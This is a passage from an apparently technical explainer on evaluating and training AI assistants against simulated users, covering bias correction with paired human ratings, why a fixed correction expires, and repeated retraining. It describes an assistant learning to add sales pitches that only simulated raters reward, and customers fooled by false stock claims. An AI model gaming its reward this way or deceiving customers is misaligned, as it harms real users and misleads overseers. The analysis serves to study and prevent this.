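The term in brackets measures the simulator's average error and removes it. The result is one percentage point higher than the 60% from people alone because the simulator rated the 200 cases slightly lower than the full 10,000. This suggests that the people in those 200 cases were slightly harder to please.

This method removes shared error, which a larger simulated population does not, because it compares the simulator with people rather than with other simulators. Its precision depends on how often the real and simulated person in a pair disagree. At best, they disagree in 11% of pairs, and the simulated person is always the one who approves. The 95% margin of error is then about 4.4 points, compared with 6.8 for the 200 people alone, so the 10,000 simulated people add as much precision as about 270 more real people would. If the two disagree in 31% of pairs, the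 margin grows to 7.6 points, and the developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulation. A later version of the method avoids this loss by giving the simulator a weight between 0 and 1.

The correction accounts for judgement errors when both members of a pair rate the same conversation. If each member has their own conversation with the assistant, it also accounts for behaviour errors. It does not account for scoring gaps or shared weaknesses, because it treats the real people's approval as the truth.

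### Why the correction expires

The 11 points apply to one assistant. If the developer subtracts them from the simulated approval rate and continues training, the agent still learns whatever pleases the simulated people, because subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the ranking of policies.

Suppose the whole error in simulated approval comes from a sales pitch for accessories, which the assistant adds to 11% of its conversations. Simulated people always approve of conversations with the pitch, and real people never do. In the other 89%, both groups approve of the same conversations, 67% of them. If further training raises the share of conversations with the pitch to 50%, simulated approval rises from 71% to 84%. Subtracting the old correction of 11 points gives an estimate of 73%, up from 60%, although real approval has fallen from 60% to 34%.

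The chi-squared divergence shows how long a correction remains usable. Let s be the standard deviation of the simulator's error over the original assistant's conversations. Training can change the average error by at most

s × √χ²,

where χ² compares the new conversations with the old ones. In the example, s is 31 points and √χ² is 1.25, so the limit is 39 points, and the error did grow by exactly that much, from 11 to 50. To trust the correction to within 4 points, the developer would have to stop once √χ² reached 0.13, when the pitch appears in about 15% of conversations. That is very little training.

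### Repeated retraining

A correction is valid only for assistants similar to the one people have used, so developers have to alternate between training and collecting human data. They train the agent for a limited time, let real people interact with the new version, add those conversations to the simulator's data, refit the simulator and repeat. Koster and colleagues did this with their redistribution mechanism. Unlike a single-number correction, refitting can teach the simulator which behaviour it had overrated, in this case the sales pitch, so that it stops rewarding that behaviour.

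Suh and colleagues recommend this for their own fine-tuned simulator, which learned only from conversations with older assistants, but they haven't tested it. They suggest occasional rounds of human data between longer periods of simulation, because collecting human data constantly would bring back the cost that simulation was meant to avoid.

How much an agent can change between rounds has to be found by experiment. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024), researchers trained simulated users only on data from an existing system that asked people about their tastes. They used 200,000 simulated users to forecast the effect of a new way of choosing the questions, and compared the forecast with a live test on 134,000 real users. They conclude that such a simulator can be useful for a new policy if its training data are reasonably varied and the policy is not radically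 different from earlier ones. Reinforcement learning easily violates the second condition because the reward does not encourage the agent to stay close to earlier policies. A penalty for departing from the last version that people have tested would make that condition more likely to hold.

Suh and colleagues also propose shortening the simulated part of each conversation. Training would start from the middle of a real conversation and simulate only the next turn or two, so errors have less time to build up. If a simulated user goes wrong in 5% of turns, ten simulated turns contain at least one error about 40% of the time, but two turns only 10% of the time. However, an assistant trained this way may not learn habits whose benefits come later, such as asking a clarifying question early on.

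Retraining does not fix a weakness that simulated customers share with real ones. It may make the weakness worse, because the new recordings can teach simulated customers to fall for the same false claims about stock that fool real customers. To prevent this, the new data would also have to include what customers think of the purchase once they know the truth, and the score would have to count it.
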